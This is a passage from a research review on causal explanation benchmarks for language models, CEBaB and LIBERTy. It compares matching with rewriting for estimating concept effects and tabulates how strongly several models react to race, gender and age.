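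On CEBaB, matching on an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than choosing a match at random. This is probably because such an encoder places texts with the same predicted rating close together, so the match tends to get the same prediction as the original and the estimated effect is close to zero. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful matches, but that doesn't explain the failure on CEBaB. Until someone reproduces the result on other data, the score of 0.34 is weak evidence that an operator should match prompts this way.

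Neither explanation of the reversal is established. Researchers could distinguish between them by having GPT-4o do the rewriting in LIBERTy, which would remove the difference in style, and by adding human edits of the same texts as a second set of references. For now, the choice of benchmark depends on the question. An operator who plans to reword prompts needs to know the effect of an edit, and CEBaB is closer to measuring that. LIBERTy is closer to measuring how the model would have responded if the writer's circumstances had been different.

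### Tests on newer models

LIBERTy is recent but uses older models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the three trained models are small. CEBaB used BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an even older type of network. All of these tests concern classification, where the model picks one of a few answers, and none measures refusals in open conversation.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERTy's disease texts with the newer models Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b. Its method uses the model under study to identify the concepts that separate the model's own predictions, and then to rewrite each text in a chain of up to 11 steps. A rewrite counts only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others do. An algorithm then builds a causal graph that runs from the text through the concepts to the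 prediction.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues did not repeat LIBERTy's comparison of methods. They point out that nobody knows the true graph of a model's reasoning, so they tested whether the graphs were stable and whether each concept's direct causes in the graph predicted that concept better than other concepts did. A graph could pass both tests and still give the wrong strength for a concept's effect on the prediction. The experiments with CHIVE measured effects on a newer model, Gemma-3-27B, but they did not compare matching with rewriting either.

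### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

LIBERTy's pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. The sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. The last row gives the effect the researchers built into the labels.

| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
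| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Built-in effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

These concepts mostly had less effect on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 than on the other three models. Toker and colleagues believe this reflects post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, but this is a conjecture because they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

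A simpler possible explanation is that the other three models had learned from labels in which race, gender and age mattered by design, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 had never seen those labels. In the violence data, Llama-3.1 was also about as sensitive to demographic concepts as to others such as department and seniority, with scores for all seven concepts between 0.21 and 0.23. GPT-4o reacted more to race in that dataset than any other model did, and its reaction was larger than the built-in effect.

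The CV scores do not show the effect of race or gender alone, because changing either one can also change the applicant's education, which strongly affected GPT-4o's scores. The prompt also told GPT-4o to use both demographic and professional information.
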